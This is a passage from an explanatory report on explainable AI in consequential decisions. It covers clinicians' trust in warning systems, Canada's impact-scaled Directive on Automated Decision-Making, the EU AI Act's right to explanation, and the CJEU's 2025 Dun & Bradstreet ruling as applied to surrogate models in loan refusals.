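In another project, Chen, Talwalkar and their collaborators looked for ways to help conference organisers match research papers with suitable reviewers. They tested a simplified version of the task on other people. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them useful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. A tool that highlighted similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, did improve decisions. This supports Zhang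 and colleagues' suggestion that a system should help people with the decision itself.

### What clinicians trust instead

Several of the intensive-care staff said they would trust an accurate warning with a poor explanation. One nurse said she would take a warning seriously even then, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Rahman and colleagues counted how many of the 14 raised each reason for trusting a system:

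| Reason | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| It agrees with their own judgement | 12 |
| It has performed well over repeated use | 11 |
| Studies show that it works and is useful | 9 |
| Its predictions are accurate, which matters more than accurate explanations | 6 |
| Respected colleagues support it | 2 |

The interviewers asked open questions, so these figures show what the interviewees thought to mention. If asked directly, more than two of the 14 might have agreed that colleagues matter.

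Most of these reasons resemble the evidence of reliability that Durán and Jongsma list, such as tests, past successes and expert judgement. The most common reason, that the system agrees with the doctor, is different and is a poor guide. A system that always agrees with her adds nothing to her judgement, while a warning about a danger she had missed can save a life. An explanation is probably most useful when she gets such a warning, since it can show her which signs to check.

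A track record is better evidence, but only if people learn how their decisions turned out. Intensive-care staff usually find out within hours whether a patient deteriorates. But if they treat a patient after a warning and she stays well, they cannot easily tell whether the treatment worked or the warning was false.

Clinicians can also examine the patient, and 12 of the 14 thought an explanation should lead them to do so. A rejected loan applicant has none of these options. She may deal with the bank's model only once, cannot see how it treated other people, and has no colleagues who have tested it. Evidence that experienced staff can manage without explanations is therefore of little use in judging what she needs.

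### Duties that grow with the impact of a decision

Canada has a rule that explicitly scales explanation with impact. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support federal administrative decisions, for example about benefits. It assigns each system to one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The levels take account of people's rights, health and finances, and of whether anyone can reverse the effects. In the version of April 2023, the duties included:

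| Duty | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Publish a general explanation of common decisions | Also explain each refusal of a benefit or service, and each regulatory action, to the person concerned |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision |
| Expert review | None at Level I | At least one expert from Level II, and at least two at Level IV |
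| Approval | None at Levels I and II | The department's deputy head at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |

The individual explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors that led to the decision. None of this requires an interpretable model, although a department using a short rule list would find it much easier to name the main factors correctly.

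The Government of Canada amended the directive again on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent, strengthen the accountability of senior officials and improve testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Under its May 2026 guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, duties are still meant to be proportionate to the impact level, and expert review and human involvement both increase with that level.

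Departments find their level by filling in a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk:

| Subject | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| The project | 22 |
| The system | 17 |
| The algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs | 15 |
| The type of decision | 8 |
| Effects on people and the environment | 52 |
| Data | 55 |
| Total | 169 |

A system with 90 points has 53% of the total, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risks, it may deduct 15% from the system's score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system falls to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department would no longer need its deputy head's approval.

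The level is only a rough measure of the stakes. Fewer than a third of the points depend directly on the effects of the decision, so a system that uses a lot of sensitive data could reach a higher level than one whose mistakes do more harm. Departments that don't know an answer also have to choose the option with the fewest points, which can lower the system's level.

The directive bases its requirements on procedural fairness, which it defines as the principle that the law demands more of a decision-making process when the decision matters more to people's rights and interests. This justification does not depend on explanations being more useful at higher stakes, which experiments have yet to show. It is close to the views of Vredenburgh and Vaassen, who argue that people deserve reasons even when a decision is correct. It also explains why the individual duty covers all refusals, including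 correct ones.

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories. As Haas and colleagues summarise, high-risk systems must meet stricter requirements for transparency, interpretability and human oversight, so that users can interpret the outputs correctly and intervene. Many medical systems fall into this category.

Article 86 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even if a person made the final choice. A bank would then have to explain what its loan officer did with the model's advice. Huang and Grote point out that an explanation of the model alone would not cover this.

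### A refusal over €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling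 decided that it had already done enough. The woman challenged that decision before a court in Vienna, which asked the European court what the law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided these points on 27 February 2025:

- **The real procedure.** The person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain how it reached the real result.
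- **Plain language.** The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.
- **No exemption for complexity.** A company still has to provide an explanation if its calculations are complicated.
- **Changed data.** A national court may accept information about how far different personal data would have led to a different result.
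- **Trade secrets.** A company that wants to keep information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at risk.

In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court adds that the person must be able to understand both which of her data the company used and how. The main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision.

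The case also shows a different approach to stakes from Canada's. Under the GDPR, the right applies to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects someone in a similarly significant way. Once the decision met that threshold, the Court did not require less explanation on the grounds that the contract was small. The stakes could also be higher than €10 suggests, because other companies might buy an assessment from the same firm and refuse her too.

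The ruling may not cover a bank's loan decision if a loan officer really weighs the model's advice, because the decision may then not be based solely on automated processing. But a company may still have to explain its assessment when someone else makes the final decision. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain its assessment even though the phone company refused the contract.

### Whether a surrogate can meet the duty

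The Court did not discuss surrogate models. Some answers follow directly from the ruling, but others are inferences that a later court could reject.

| What a bank gives a rejected applicant | Does it meet the duty? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The complete formula of a complex model | No | Settled |
| An account of a different calculation from the one it used | No | Settled |
| Changes to her data that would have changed the real model's answer | A national court may accept this | Settled |
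| A surrogate that would have approved her | Almost certainly not | Inference |
| A surrogate that also refuses her, for an unverified reason | Doubtful | Inference |
| A plain account of a surrogate proved equivalent to the model | Probably | Inference |

A surrogate that would have approved the applicant has much the same fault as Dun & Bradstreet's account, which suggested good credit when the real assessment had found the opposite. The bank could not defend the surrogate by saying that it matches the real model in 95% of cases, because the applicant has a right to an explanation of her own result.

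A surrogate can also predict a decision correctly but give the wrong reason for it, as the employment rule did for the bank that refused everyone under 25. If that bank told a 24-year-old that she had not worked long enough, she would not learn that it had used her age, even though the Court requires that she be able to understand which data it used. She would also lose her best ground for contesting the refusal.

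The bank could reply that the Court wants a short explanation, and that every short explanation simplifies. That is a good reason to leave out minor factors or exact weights, but the employment rule replaces the real reason with one the model did not use. A bank that relied on a surrogate would have to show that the surrogate's reasons were also the model's.

A surrogate is in a much stronger position if it has been proved to give the same answer as the model on every possible input. The Court was willing to accept information about how changed data would change the result, which describes a model's behaviour and not its inner workings. An equivalent decision tree provides this for any change the applicant might ask about, even if it isn't the procedure the computer followed. If the whole tree were too long to send to her, her own path through it might still be short enough to put into plain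 words.

A bank may not need a surrogate. It could change one item in the application at a time, run its real model, and report which changes would have led to approval. Its report would then describe the model that made the decision. But the Court said only that a national court could find such information sufficient in a case like this one. An applicant who is told "With €200 more income, we would have approved you" still doesn't know whether the bank also used her age or address, so one counterfactual may not be enough.

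The same reasoning applies to the other designs. A bank that uses a short points score can explain the real procedure directly, but it still has to put the applicant's points and the cut-off into words. An equation with 42 features would probably not be enough of an explanation on its own. A bank that uses a hybrid model and decides every application automatically owes the same explanation to rejected applicants whose cases go to the black box.

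Applicants can rarely tell whether an explanation is true. The court in Vienna worried about this, and its expert had proposed giving the woman a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a general right to such a list, which could contain other people's data. That information must go to the authority or court, which then decides what she may see.

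The GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work. An authority could ask for the cases on which a surrogate and the real model disagree, and for the results of changing one fact at a time. It could then find out why the bank really refused the 24-year-old, which she could not have discovered from the bank's letter.
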